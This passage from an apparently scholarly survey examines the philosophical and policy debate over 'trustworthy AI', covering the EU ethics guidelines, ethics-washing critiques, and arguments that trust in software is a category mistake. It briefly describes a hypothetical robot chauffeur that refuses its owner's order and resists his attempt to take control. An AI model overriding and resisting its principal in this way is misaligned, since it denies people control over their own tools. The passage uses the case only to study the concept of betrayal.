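| Transparency | People can trace how the system works | The system and its records |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system takes account of the whole range of human abilities and needs, and is accessible | The system and its designers |
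| Societal and environmental well-being | AI contributes to positive social change and ecological responsibility | The purposes for which people use it |
| Accountability | Someone is responsible for AI systems and their outcomes | The organisation |

The requirements come with an assessment list, a set of questions that organisations can use to check whether they have met each requirement. The Commission planned to test the list with companies and other users from summer 2019, and the group was to review the results in early 2020. The group published a revised list in July 2020. The list is for self-assessment, so the organisation that built the system also judges the answers.

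As the table suggests, several of the requirements are not really about software. In a passage of the guidelines quoted by the philosopher Reinhardt, the group writes that trust concerns both the technology's own properties and the whole "socio-technical" system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. The group compares AI to aviation, nuclear power and food safety, where public trust depends on how the whole industry operates as well as on the parts of an aircraft or reactor. According to Freiman, Ryan counts three objects of trust in the guidelines: the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the socio-technical system as a whole.

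This answers the worry about misuse, at least in principle, because a reliable X-ray reader used by a dishonest insurer would not be part of a trustworthy system. It also makes trustworthiness harder to judge. The guidelines have no rule for combining assessments of the three objects, so it is unclear whether "trustworthy" describes good software from a company with a poor record, or a mediocre program that a careful hospital checks at every step. A buyer who sees a product labeled "trustworthy" can't tell from the label alone which of the three someone has examined.

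The philosopher Margit Sutrop complains in *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that the guidelines aim to build trust in AI without explaining what trust is. This is slightly unfair, because their glossary borrows a definition of trust as beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. The glossary also says that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines. But the definition has little bearing on the rest of the document. None of the seven requirements concerns whether an AI system is benevolent, and a reader could apply all of them without having seen the glossary.

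### What "trustworthy" adds to "lawful, safe and fair"

Most of Floridi's argument would survive if the group had published the same text without the word "trustworthy", as "Seven Requirements for AI". AI would still have large benefits, ethical uncertainty would still do harm, the law would still leave gaps, and companies would still pick the principles that suit them. The conclusion would be that Europe needs one public benchmark for AI that meets the seven requirements. "Lawful, safe and fair" would be slightly too narrow as a summary of them, because it leaves out human oversight and the environment, but adding those two would fix that.

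Only the second step loses something, because it says that AI must work in ways that anyone *can trust* will be beneficial, which adds a condition about evidence. If a lender's algorithm were lawful, safe and fair, but the lender showed nobody outside the company how it worked, customers would have no good grounds for depending on the lender, and some might reasonably go elsewhere. For Floridi's purposes, AI must be good and people must be able to find out that it is.

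This adds to "lawful, safe and fair", and it fits the idea from the start of the dispute that people should be able to *reasonably* trust AI. But the guidelines already cover most of it under transparency and accountability, so a critic could accept the point and still call the word "trustworthy" redundant.

Soft ethics offers a better case for the word "trustworthy". Floridi points out that the law can't foresee every situation. When it doesn't, someone has to decide what to do, and the public has to hope that they decide well. If the law and a checklist could specify everything a developer ought to do, an inspector could check the work and nobody would need to trust anyone's judgement. Baier had much the same thing in mind when she said that trusting somebody means giving them discretion. No list of requirements could fully replace trustworthiness in this sense. But the discretion belongs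 to the developer, the hospital or the regulator, so this is an argument for trustworthy organisations and gives no reason to apply the word to the software.

The guidelines also fit badly with Floridi and Taddeo's account of trust as delegation without supervision, since the first of the seven requirements is human oversight. Floridi does not use their definition in the 2019 comment, and his policy argument does not need it, so someone can reject everything he and Taddeo wrote about trust between artificial agents and still accept the case for a benchmark.

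### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented European universities in the expert group, attacked the group's guidelines in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as soon as they came out. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Metzinger says that the talk of trustworthiness is really about developing future markets, with ethics debates serving as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". On this view, robust AI would help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. Metzinger also calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and says they ignore long-term risks.

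Much of this came from Metzinger's experience in the group. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that monitors automated decision-making, reports in *No red lines* that he wanted the guidelines to include "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe would rule out altogether. Industry representatives pushed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. It refers instead to concerns and to tensions between principles, which developers should weigh up and document. AlgorithmWatch counted 23 experts from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM among the group's 52 members. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a blog post written the day after the guidelines were published, Häggström shares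 the disappointment and quotes Metzinger's view that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time.

The usual name for this is ethics washing. Freiman quotes a definition by the researcher Ben Green, in which companies embrace the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation, without committing to ethical behaviour. Floridi took the problem seriously too. In another article from 2019, he described several related tactics, which Freiman summarises. In "ethics shopping", a company adopts only the principles that justify what it has already done. "Ethics bluewashing" is public relations in place of real change, "ethics lobbying" is promoting self-regulation to keep new laws away, and "ethics dumping" is moving unethical work to countries with weaker rules. He and Metzinger therefore agreed that companies abuse ethics, but disagreed about whether the guidelines were a remedy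 or another example of the abuse.

Floridi cites Metzinger's article and replies to the charges that the guidelines are weak, because nobody enforces them, and unhelpful, because they are too general and join a long line of documents that have had little effect. He answers the first charge by saying that the guidelines presuppose existing law, can guide conduct where no law exists, and will inform future legislation. In reply to the second, he grants that they are not very original, but says that originality would have been a little worrying after more than half a century of debate. He thinks they are valuable because they are the closest thing the EU has to a comprehensive and authoritative standard. He also disagrees with people who think Europe should catch up in AI first and worry about ethics later, citing climate change and social media platforms' interference in democracy as examples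 of what happens when planning comes too late.

The reply is stronger on law than Metzinger's article allows. Floridi predicted that the guidelines would be a first step towards legislation, and the EU has since adopted a binding law, the AI Act. If companies meant the guidelines to keep regulation away, they failed. The vocabulary of trustworthiness has also carried over. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes a technical standard called the "AI Trustworthiness Framework", which is meant to help companies show that they comply with the Act. This does not prove that the guidelines led to the law, which might have come sooner without them.

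Floridi does not answer the complaint about red lines, and that complaint weakens his own argument. A benchmark is supposed to settle what qualifies as trustworthy, but if every principle is open to trade-offs that the developer only has to record, it is hard to say what would make a system fail. He also does not respond to the point about industry's influence on the group, although he discloses that he was a member and that Google Europe, also a member, had funded some of his research. The number of company experts is a reason to look closely at what the group took out, though it doesn't show that the guidelines are bad.

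In the same article, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. Times Higher Education later reported a similar verdict from a conference, that the guidelines were strongly dominated by industry and had no real normative substance but were still the best thing on the planet.

Metzinger later became warmer towards the ideal itself. He assessed the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, written for Tagesspiegel Background with Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna and another member of the group. They repeat that there are fundamental conceptual problems with calling a technology trustworthy, but they find the Commission's sustained emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable" and were encouraged that it kept the Commission,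 "albeit indirectly", to an approach based on ethics. They thought the White Paper's strongest proposal was for checks on AI before anyone sells it in Europe, though they objected to limiting these to sectors labelled high-risk. They were still critical of the process, concluding that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The Commission had published the White Paper without waiting for the group's final results.

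A year later an interviewer for the German university magazine *Forschung & Lehre* (2021) asked Metzinger whether insisting on ethical standards might have been the wrong direction. Metzinger said no, and called the basic European idea "goldrichtig", or exactly right. He argued that if people could not trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, ethically trustworthy technology might put Europe ahead. This is close to the commercial reasoning he had mocked in 2019 as a story about future markets. He seems to have objected less to selling trustworthy AI than to selling AI under that label without making it trustworthy. One of the best-known critics of the phrase therefore came to support the goal, which suggests that the conceptual objection and the policy question are fairly independent.

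### How other guidelines use the word

Many organisations besides the EU group have written about trust in AI. For *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) combined the samples from five earlier surveys of AI ethics guidelines and added newer documents. She collected more than 120 documents from governments, companies and research bodies, or roughly 100 after removing duplicates. Reinhardt acknowledges that the collection leans towards documents in English. She looked at how each document used the term "trustworthiness" rather than starting from a fixed definition.

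Reinhardt found that the guidelines that mention trust nearly always treat it as something good to build, foster, earn or maintain. Only a few warn against trusting too much. They disagree about who should trust, and about whom or what people should trust. Companies tend to write about customers and users, while other documents address the general public, or doctors in the case of health care. The principles listed for trustworthy AI include transparency, reliability, privacy, fairness, human oversight, economic growth and the good of ecosystems, but no single principle appears in every document that discusses what makes AI trustworthy. Reinhardt concludes that trustworthiness is turning into an umbrella term for everything people consider good, and risks becoming a buzzword that nobody can put into practice.

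Floridi could use Reinhardt's finding as evidence for his own fifth step. If a hundred documents use "trustworthy" to mean different things, that is a reason to adopt one authoritative definition, and the EU guidelines at least define the term. A survey of documents from so many different bodies was also unlikely to find one principle in all of them. The finding is a stronger objection to everyday uses of the word, because a company that calls its product trustworthy can mean almost anything, and the public has no shared definition to check the claim against.

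Reinhardt's point about conflicts applies more directly to the EU guidelines. Transparency and privacy can conflict, since it may be impossible to open a system to inspection without exposing the personal data it was trained on. Guidelines rarely specify which principle should give way. According to Reinhardt, this invites cherry-picking, because users can't know which principles a developer applied. A single benchmark with seven requirements and no order of priority would stop companies from shopping between lists of principles, the practice Floridi compares to a supermarket, but they could still choose which requirements to follow. Reinhardt mentions three possible responses without choosing between them: shortening the list, ranking the principles, or questioning whether trustworthiness is the right idea for AI at all.

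Reinhardt also noticed that most guidelines value trust for its benefits. For example, an Australian government framework lists what AI could do for the economy and the environment, then says that citizens will need to trust AI applications for the country to get these benefits. This has the same form as Floridi's second step, and Reinhardt sees a gap in it, because people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is. A human-sounding voice makes a virtual assistant easier to trust without making it any more trustworthy. Developers could therefore meet every requirement and find that the public still doesn't use their systems. There would still be good reasons to make AI fair and safe, but getting more people to use it might not be one of them.

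Krüger and Wilson reach a harsher conclusion in *The problem with trust* (2022), a commentary on policy and academic writing about AI in public and private services. They argue that this writing increasingly treats trust as a commodity, a raw material like data, because providers need people's trust to collect data at scale. Meanwhile, they argue, writers pay less attention to whether the services are reliable enough to deserve trust. They think this also harms providers, because it hides how trust develops and makes trust less likely to develop. Floridi's version is less open to this criticism than many others, since he asks for AI that benefits everyone and not simply for more trust. But his comment also describes ethics as giving Europe a competitive advantage, which could raise the same concern.

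In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (2024), a close reading of the EU guidelines, Stamboliev and Christiaens offer an explanation for why such a vague term became popular. They borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a term open enough for groups with different demands to unite behind it. They don't think the exercise was pointless, because "Trustworthy AI" let ethicists, lawyers and companies work on one text. But in their reading, industry's demands prevailed over those of the other groups. This makes Metzinger's complaint more general, since the vagueness that made agreement possible also made it easier for the strongest party to decide what the agreement meant. Their reading can't show what each participant intended, but it fits what AlgorithmWatch reported about the red lines.

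Reinhardt suggests that the public may need "institutionalized forms of distrust" more than it needs greater trust in AI. Democracies already work this way, with courts and parliaments that check governments because nobody should have to simply trust a government to behave well. For AI, she has in mind binding standards and mandatory auditing and monitoring, and she warns that calls for trust can sometimes take the place of strict law. Her position is closer to Floridi's than it sounds, since *AI4People* also recommends institutions of this kind, including audits, an oversight agency and redress schemes, though partly as ways to build public trust.

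## Why critics call trust in software a category mistake

When Thomas Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", he was alleging what philosophers call a category mistake, which means ascribing to a thing a property that things of its kind can neither have nor lack. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term. In his best-known example, retold in The Philosophers' Magazine, a visitor to a university sees the libraries, laboratories and other buildings, and then asks where the university is. The visitor has taken the university for one more building, when it is the way the buildings and the people in them work together. Ryle thought philosophers made a similar mistake when they treated the mind as a second, non-physical thing alongside the body.

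In earlier work, Ryle looked for category mistakes in single sentences. "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" makes sense and "Saturday is in bed" does not, so he concluded that Ryle and Saturday belong to different categories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he regarded such sentences as absurd rather than false. Denying a false sentence, such as "two plus two is five", gives a truth, but "the number two isn't blue" sounds about as odd as "the number two is blue".

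If trusting software is a category mistake in this strict sense, it should be as absurd to call a chatbot untrustworthy as to call it trustworthy. Most people don't hear it that way. Viehoff (2023) points out that people readily say they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the flat properly. Whether a sentence sounds odd can also depend on what speakers assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives the example of "the priest is pregnant", which sounds wrong only to people who assume that all priests are men. So we can't tell whether "trustworthy AI" makes sense from how it sounds.

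Ryle also thought that most words change meaning between contexts while keeping a common root. "Trust" may work like this, with one meaning for batteries and a related one for friends, in which case using the word for both would be harmless. The mistake would be to reason from one meaning to the other. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Ryle, a woman came home in a Chevrolet and a flood of tears, and the mistake is to conclude that she came home in two things. Someone who trusts an app to work and concludes that it owes them something makes a similar mistake. This version of the charge is easier to defend, but it applies only to the inference, not to the phrase "trustworthy AI".

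### Ryan's five components of trust

Ryan lists what the rational, affective and normative accounts of trust require for A to trust B to do X, then checks whether AI meets each requirement. This argument is more detailed and doesn't depend on how sentences sound.

The first is confidence, because A must expect B to do X. Ryan imagines a friend who promises to climb Everest with him but never follows through on such plans. Someone who expects the friend to back out doesn't trust them to come. Many people lack this confidence in AI, and Ryan cites a survey in which half of 1,000 Americans said they were fearful about it. But people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too, so he sees no barrier in principle to confidence in AI.

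The second condition is competence. If the friend sincerely means to climb Everest but is badly unfit, A has no reason to think they can do it. Ryan treats this mostly as an engineering problem for AI, since chess programs that were once inadequate now beat champions. The third condition is vulnerability: A must have something to lose if B fails. AI meets this condition because passengers depend on self-driving cars and bank customers on lending software. Ryan adds that AI can also harm people who never chose to use it.

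The accounts agree on these three components and differ on the other two: whether B could betray A and what motive B must have. The table combines Ryan's comparison of the accounts with his verdict on AI.

| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Competence | Required | Required | Required | Yes, for suitable tasks |
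| Vulnerability | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Possible betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| Motive | Any or none | Goodwill towards A | A commitment to the relationship with A | No |

On the affective account of trust, B must be moved by the fact that A is counting on them. Ryan allows that engineers could program an AI system to have something like motives, but denies that it could consciously feel satisfaction or suffering. Therefore, nothing would matter to it, including A's trust. Ryan cites Mariarosaria Taddeo's papers for the point that artificial agents act on their designers' criteria and have no emotions, though the two disagree about what trust requires.

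On the normative account, a trustee must understand what the truster expects, be free to decide whether to do it, and be someone the truster could reasonably blame. Suppose a friend asks you to keep a secret, then tells you they have a politician locked in the basement. You should go to the police, even though the friend may feel betrayed. Ryan holds that a trustee must be able to make this kind of judgement and answer for it, and that AI can do neither.

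Ryan concludes that the remaining account, the rational one, describes reliance rather than trust, so people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He therefore wants people to replace the label "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop it altogether.

### The car that would not run a red light

Ryan's main example of the difference between betrayal and disappointment is a 2015 thought experiment by the philosopher Herman Tavani. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a humanlike robot chauffeur, "Johnny-Bot", to put him at ease. His wife needs to get to hospital urgently, so he tells Johnny-Bot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and resists when he tries to take control.

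Tavani says he would feel let down by Johnny-Bot's refusal, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal because, given its software, it could not freely have done otherwise. Ryan agrees and adds that only full moral agents can betray anyone. On this view, Tavani trusted the robot more than was warranted, and disappointment is the fitting response.

The Johnny-Bot example doesn't isolate the effect of being a machine, because a human chauffeur who refused to run a red light out of concern for everyone in the car might not have betrayed Tavani either. A better test would be a failure that would clearly be a betrayal if a person did it. Suppose the car secretly took longer routes past the shops of paying advertisers. Its owner might well feel betrayed, but probably by the company that arranged this and not by the car. This case supports Ryan's view better than Johnny-Bot does.

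### Does Ryan beg the question?

Ryan says that the components of trust come in degrees, and that a relationship needs "many" of them to count as trust. AI has three of the five, so his conclusion follows only if the other two, the possibility of betrayal and the right motive, are both necessary. Defenders of the rational account deny that they are.

Ryan also states the fifth component in two ways. In the introduction, A must believe that B acts for affective or normative reasons, which excludes the rational account by definition. Later, the component includes the option that B's motive doesn't matter, so the rational account qualifies. He therefore needs an independent reason to say that rational trust isn't really trust.

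Ryan offers several objections to the rational account of trust. One is Nancy Nyquist Potter's example of a sexist employer, whose staff could trust him under that account. Onora O'Neill observes that people sometimes trust others with poor records, and Ryan adds that peace treaties and amnesties depend on this. O'Neill also says that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about whether to trust them.

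The employer example won't persuade someone who thinks of trust as prediction, because they can accept that the women trust him to obey the law. The treaty example works only if predictions must rest on past behaviour alone. Former enemies may have good reason to expect a treaty to hold because war has become too expensive, whatever they did before. Disagreement about whom to trust is also compatible with trust being prediction. In Taddeo's model, two agents can look at the same record and reach different decisions because one has more to lose. Ryan's reasons show that people often mean more by "trust" than a forecast, but not that a forecast can never be trust.

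This makes the argument weak against Diego Gambetta, for whom trust is a judgement of probability, and against Taddeo. But it doesn't beg the question against Russell Hardin, whose encapsulated interest account requires the trustee to have a motive. Hardin, one of the best-known theorists of self-interested trust, agrees with Ryan about machines. In a passage quoted by Hatherley in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), he wrote, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". He would not trust it even if someone had programmed it to discover and serve his interests, although he might come to rely on it heavily.

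Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, describe a dilemma for defenders of the phrase "trustworthy AI". If trust is based only on evidence about performance, it is hard to say how trustworthy AI differs from reliable AI. If trust requires goodwill, critics can call trustworthy AI a category mistake. This dilemma may be more useful to Ryan than his dismissal of the rational account, because he could accept Gambetta's use of "trust" and then ask what the word adds when applied to a machine.

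### Trusting AI and being wrong about it

Another problem is that Ryan's list mostly describes the trustor's state of mind. The trustor has confidence in the other party, believes it is competent, might feel betrayed by it, and thinks it has a certain motive. A lonely person who believes that a chatbot cares about them could meet all of these conditions despite being wrong about the chatbot, as people often are about those they trust.

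Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced, in O'Neill's sense. But misplaced trust is still trust, so his answer implies that people can trust AI, but not that AI can deserve their trust. The argument therefore supports "AI cannot be trustworthy" better than "AI cannot be trusted". That may be enough for a dispute about trustworthy AI, since nobody needs to deny that some users feel trust.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust distinguishes trust that lacks good grounds from trust that isn't plausible because the conditions for it don't exist, as between people who feel only antagonism toward each other. Those people are still the kind of thing that can be trusted. A user who credits a chatbot with concern for them might similarly be making an ordinary false claim, which evidence about the software could correct. To show that the user's error is a category mistake, Ryan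 would have to show that software could not have that motive at all, and he argues this only for the AI of his time.

The strict version of the charge also creates a problem for the critics. If machines are the wrong kind of thing to trust, they are presumably also the wrong kind of thing to distrust. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that the debate has neglected this consequence of agent-centred accounts. Ryan accepts part of it. He says his argument is no reason to distrust AI, because Karen Jones left room for reliance between trust and distrust. But a patient who doubts a diagnostic program may want to say they distrust it. Calling it unreliable would leave out the suspicion that somebody built it to serve an insurer. Critics would direct that suspicion at the builder.

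### What trust is for

Pepijn Al, a philosopher who also opposes talk of trust in AI, thinks the usual objection, that AI lacks the right characteristics, is vulnerable. Al points out in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) that this objection denies the trust some people experience. It also invites the reply that we trust other nonhuman things, such as animals and institutions.

In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al argues instead that trust has a specific function that is missing between people and AI. Many people watch what Netflix recommends and follow Google Maps without knowing how either works, but in Al's view this does not mean they trust these systems.

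An argument of this kind could build on Jones's later view that a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a compelling reason to act. Knowing that someone is counting on them to feed the cat can make a neighbour more likely to remember. A spam filter doesn't work any better because its owner counts on it. A guide dog is a harder case, since it may respond to its owner's confidence without understanding what the owner expects.

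Critics who argue from function can accept that people feel trust towards machines and explain why the feeling doesn't serve its usual function. This avoids Al's first worry about the standard objection. Their conclusion is also more modest, because using a tool where it lacks its usual function isn't necessarily impossible or absurd. Trusting AI would be pointless or misleading, but the word "trust" might still serve some other purpose there.

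### Patients, doctors and diagnostic software

Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt applied the objection to medicine in a short 2019 piece in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Why we cannot trust artificial intelligence in medicine*. Hatherley developed a longer argument the following year.

Hatherley compares two people who rely on someone else. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month, and his plan depends on her doing it again. Brendan has a painful chronic illness and goes to Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years. Only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley considers three explanations of the difference: Hardin's encapsulated interest, the goodwill required by Annette Baier and Jones, and the obligation a doctor takes on. AI meets none of these conditions, because it has no interests or goodwill and nobody could sensibly blame it for a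 fatal misdiagnosis. People would instead blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley suggests that saying we trust AI is like saying we trust the sun to rise.

The comparison with the sun leaves out the people who design a diagnostic program and sell it to hospitals. They have duties to the people the program affects, as Hatherley's own list of people to blame shows.

The more original part of Hatherley's argument is about doctors. If AI were just another instrument, like a stethoscope, patients would still trust the doctor who interprets it. But if software diagnoses, predicts and selects treatments better than doctors do, doctors ought to defer to it, and hospitals would lose much of the benefit if they didn't. If doctors did defer, patients would depend less on the doctor's judgement and more on something they can't trust. Hatherley cites a 2019 review which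 found that deep learning already matched clinicians in some diagnostic tasks, though only 14 of the 31,587 articles in the search had compared the two on the same test data.

A doctor can defer to a better source of information without ending a trusting relationship with a patient. A doctor who follows a blood test still decides which test to order, explains the result and helps the patient choose what to do. Patients may even trust a doctor more for knowing when to defer. Hatherley's worry is more serious if the doctor no longer has the knowledge to question the software, or if a hospital uses the software to replace time with a doctor. Both problems depend on how hospitals use AI, and calling it "reliable" instead of "trustworthy" would not prevent them.

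### The three alleged harms

Ryan also argues that talk of trustworthy AI does harm by undermining the value of trust between people, encouraging people to anthropomorphise machines, and diverting responsibility from those who build and use them. These are claims about effects, and their truth doesn't depend on whether machines can be trusted, so the conceptual argument doesn't establish them.

| Alleged harm | Evidence that would support it | What the critics offer |
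|---|---|---|
| It cheapens trust between people | People who speak of trusting machines come to value or practise trust between people less | Ryan's claim about the importance of human trust, and Hatherley's prediction about doctors |
| It anthropomorphises machines | People credit the same system with more feelings or intentions when its label is "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" | Examples of people treating machines as human |
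| It moves responsibility away from developers | Users, courts or regulators blame developers less when they think of a system as trustworthy | Arguments about responsibility for autonomous systems, and examples from the car industry |

The first harm has the least support. Ryan gives no data on whether talk about machines changes how people treat each other. English speakers already use "trust" for batteries and apps, as Viehoff's examples show, and any claim that this has made them treat their friends worse would need evidence. Hatherley's prediction is easier to test, because researchers could compare patients' trust in their doctors before and after a hospital adopts diagnostic software. But a fall in trust would be an effect of the software or how the hospital used it, not necessarily of the word "trust".

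The second harm is more plausible because people sometimes treat machines as if they were human. Freiman notes that people who anthropomorphise assistants such as Siri and Alexa often give them some moral status. It remains unclear how much the word "trustworthy" contributes. A human name and a friendly voice seem more likely causes than a phrase in a policy document that few users will read. An experiment could separate these effects by changing only the label or only the voice, but neither Ryan nor Freiman reports one.

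Freiman treats the third harm as a consequence of the second. If people mistake a system for a moral agent, they may hold it responsible and fail to examine the people who designed, deployed or audited it. Some philosophers have argued for shifting responsibility without using the word "trust". Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over a learning machine's actions to take responsibility for them. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because its car had made the decision, though he thinks manufacturers would probably do so if the law let them.

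Ryan's evidence that calling AI trustworthy lets developers avoid responsibility is mixed. He reports that makers of self-driving cars were acknowledging responsibility, partly so that disputes over it would not slow their progress. A company could still exploit the word "trustworthy" in its advertising or in court, but the EU guidelines he criticises include accountability among their seven requirements, and he quotes that passage in support of his own view. Experiments on whether people feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine are relevant to users, but not to how a court would treat a developer.

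The harms also require different solutions. A new label might help if the current one misleads people, but if companies escape responsibility because the law is unclear, legislators have to change the law regardless of the wording in the guidelines.

### What the objection leaves of the EU guidelines

Ryan finds three objects of trust in the guidelines and argues only against trusting the technology itself. He says explicitly that he isn't ruling out trust in individuals or organisations. He concludes that the field should put more effort into making organisations trustworthy, which is also what much of the guidelines is about.

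The philosophers Jeff Buechner and Tavani argued in 2011 that people have a default trust in whole networks, such as everyone involved in an eBay auction, and that software can belong to such networks. Ryan answers that buyers trust eBay, or the people who work there, to deal properly with fraud, but merely rely on the website and its recommendations. He adds, using one of their own examples, that a passenger who gets bad service may resent the airline without resenting any member of its staff, so trusting a whole doesn't mean trusting each of its parts.

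Much of the guidelines is compatible with that reply. If people can trust an airline without trusting every part of it, they may be able to trust a hospital's diagnostic service without trusting the software inside it. Freiman reports that Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong take roughly this view. They think trust in AI systems makes sense only if "AI system" includes the people involved, and that product standards can't produce trust without a culture in which the public takes part. They are also sceptical of attempts to sell trustworthy AI as a ready-made label.

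Hatherley's criticism of the guidelines is harder to defend. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* sets aside trust in groups and institutions to focus on trust between individuals, but then calls the European pursuit of trustworthy AI a conceptual misunderstanding. That conclusion would follow only if the guidelines were about the machine alone.

Freiman distinguishes two versions of the view that trust in technology is really about people. On the strong version, someone who trusts a bridge is really trusting its builders and maintainers. On the weak version, they do trust the bridge, but on closer inspection they trust those people too. The strong version requires the expert group to reword what it says about trusting the technology itself, while the weak version requires only that any account of such trust also consider the people behind the technology.

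Freiman sympathises with the critics but predicted in 2022 that policymakers and companies would not adopt the term "reliable AI", and thought that correcting their vocabulary would probably waste effort. The prediction has held so far in Europe, as the name of the "AI Trustworthiness Framework" shows. Freiman would rather philosophers studied who holds power over AI and why some communities distrust it.

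### Why Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI

Ryan restricts his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems designed for specific or limited tasks. He does so because the expert group was concerned with narrow AI, and because general AI, with cognitive abilities like a person's, was still speculative. This distinction was reasonable in 2020, but it fits current language models less well, since one model can write software, summarise a contract and discuss a patient's symptoms.

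A wider range of abilities doesn't answer the objection by itself, because it adds to competence, which Ryan already granted. A system could perform every task a doctor performs without caring about its patients. Ryan's argument would fail for a system that could consciously care about the trustor, or that could understand a commitment and answer for breaking it, but general intelligence as he defines it guarantees neither. He limits his claim, however, and doesn't say that no machine could ever have these capacities. According to Freiman's summary, Margit Sutrop goes further and allows that people could trust a humanlike AI directly, because trust is a two-way relation in which the trustee expresses goodwill and commitment.

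This restriction makes the category-mistake charge weaker than it first sounds. No improvement in engineering could make a category mistake such as "Saturday is in bed" true. If a future machine could deserve trust, then today's software doesn't deserve it because it lacks certain capacities, and critics have to show that each new kind of system still lacks them.

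## Replies that machines can be trusted

Most critics of "trustworthy AI" use an argument that Zanotti and colleagues set out in three lines:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps to moral obligations towards the trustor.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" must reject a premise or show that "trustworthy" means something different when applied to machines. Few philosophers dispute the second premise. Zanotti and colleagues mention that a future machine with consciousness and free will might meet the condition, but set this aside as conjecture because regulators are dealing with today's systems.

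In a 2022 paper, Georg Starke and three colleagues accept that a trustworthy thing needs intentions of some kind, but they define intention loosely enough that software can have one. According to *Misplaced trust and distrust*, a later article by Starke and Marcello Ienca, these are the intentions that developers build into a system, and users should ask whether those intentions fit their own. A critic could accept this and say that the intentions still belong to the developers.

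The other replies leave the second premise alone.

### Trust without questions

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen drops the motive condition. In a 2022 paper, Nguyen describes trusting something as putting it "outside the space of evaluation and deliberation", which means relying on it without wondering whether it will work. As Viehoff explains, the trustor is disposed both to accept immediately that the thing will work and to dismiss questions about that acceptance. A climber can have this attitude to a rope, and nearly everyone has it to the ground they walk on. Nguyen counts both as trust in the full, literal sense.

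Nguyen's account rests on the idea that trust lets people make other people and things part of their own ability to act, since nobody could do much while checking everything they use. Many philosophers think instead that trust helps people manage their dependence on each other. Viehoff gives the example of a violinist whose bow fails during a concert. The violinist would feel something worse than ordinary disappointment, though probably not betrayal.

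*Caveat Usor*, a conference abstract on trust in AI, adapts the definition to software that supplies information. A person trusts such a system in some domain if they have an attitude of not questioning its output about that domain. By this definition, trust in AI is already common, as when someone asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol and copies down the answer.

Nguyen's account doesn't simply add machines to the list of things people can trust. It also changes the verdict on some relationships between people.

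| Case | Trust as reliance on goodwill | Trust as an unquestioning attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's neighbours set their clocks by him and never wonder whether he will appear | Reliance only | Trust |
| A climber hangs from a rope without thinking about it | Reliance only | Trust |
| Parents believe in a babysitter's goodwill but keep checking the nursery camera | Trust | Reliance only |

The babysitter case fits a pattern the philosopher Emma Gordon described in 2022, in which someone seems to trust a person while still monitoring them. Viehoff concludes from such disagreements that there are competing concepts of trust, although he allows that trust might have several forms. *Caveat Usor* takes the second view, treating trust as a cluster of related attitudes, only some of which require the trusted party to have feelings or motives.

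The main weakness of Nguyen's account is that it describes the attitude of trust without saying when that attitude is a good idea. People stop asking questions when they are tired or lazy, as well as when they have good evidence. An account of *trustworthy* AI would need to add a standard, and the obvious one is that a system is trustworthy if people can safely stop checking it. This is stricter than ordinary reliability, since a translation program might be good enough to use with a human editor but not without one. But it is still a standard of performance, so a critic could call a system that meets it "very reliable" instead of "trustworthy" without leaving anything out.

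*Caveat Usor* adds that nobody should trust an AI system blindly, however well designed it is. Users should stay vigilant, which means being ready to suspend their unquestioning attitude when they notice signs of a fault. They shouldn't search for such signs, because searching is incompatible with trust. This is sensible advice for a car, which often makes a strange noise before it breaks down. It is less useful for a chatbot, whose wrong answers can look as fluent as its right ones. Users may have to search for errors, which on this account would mean they no longer trust the chatbot.

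### When a doctor stops checking

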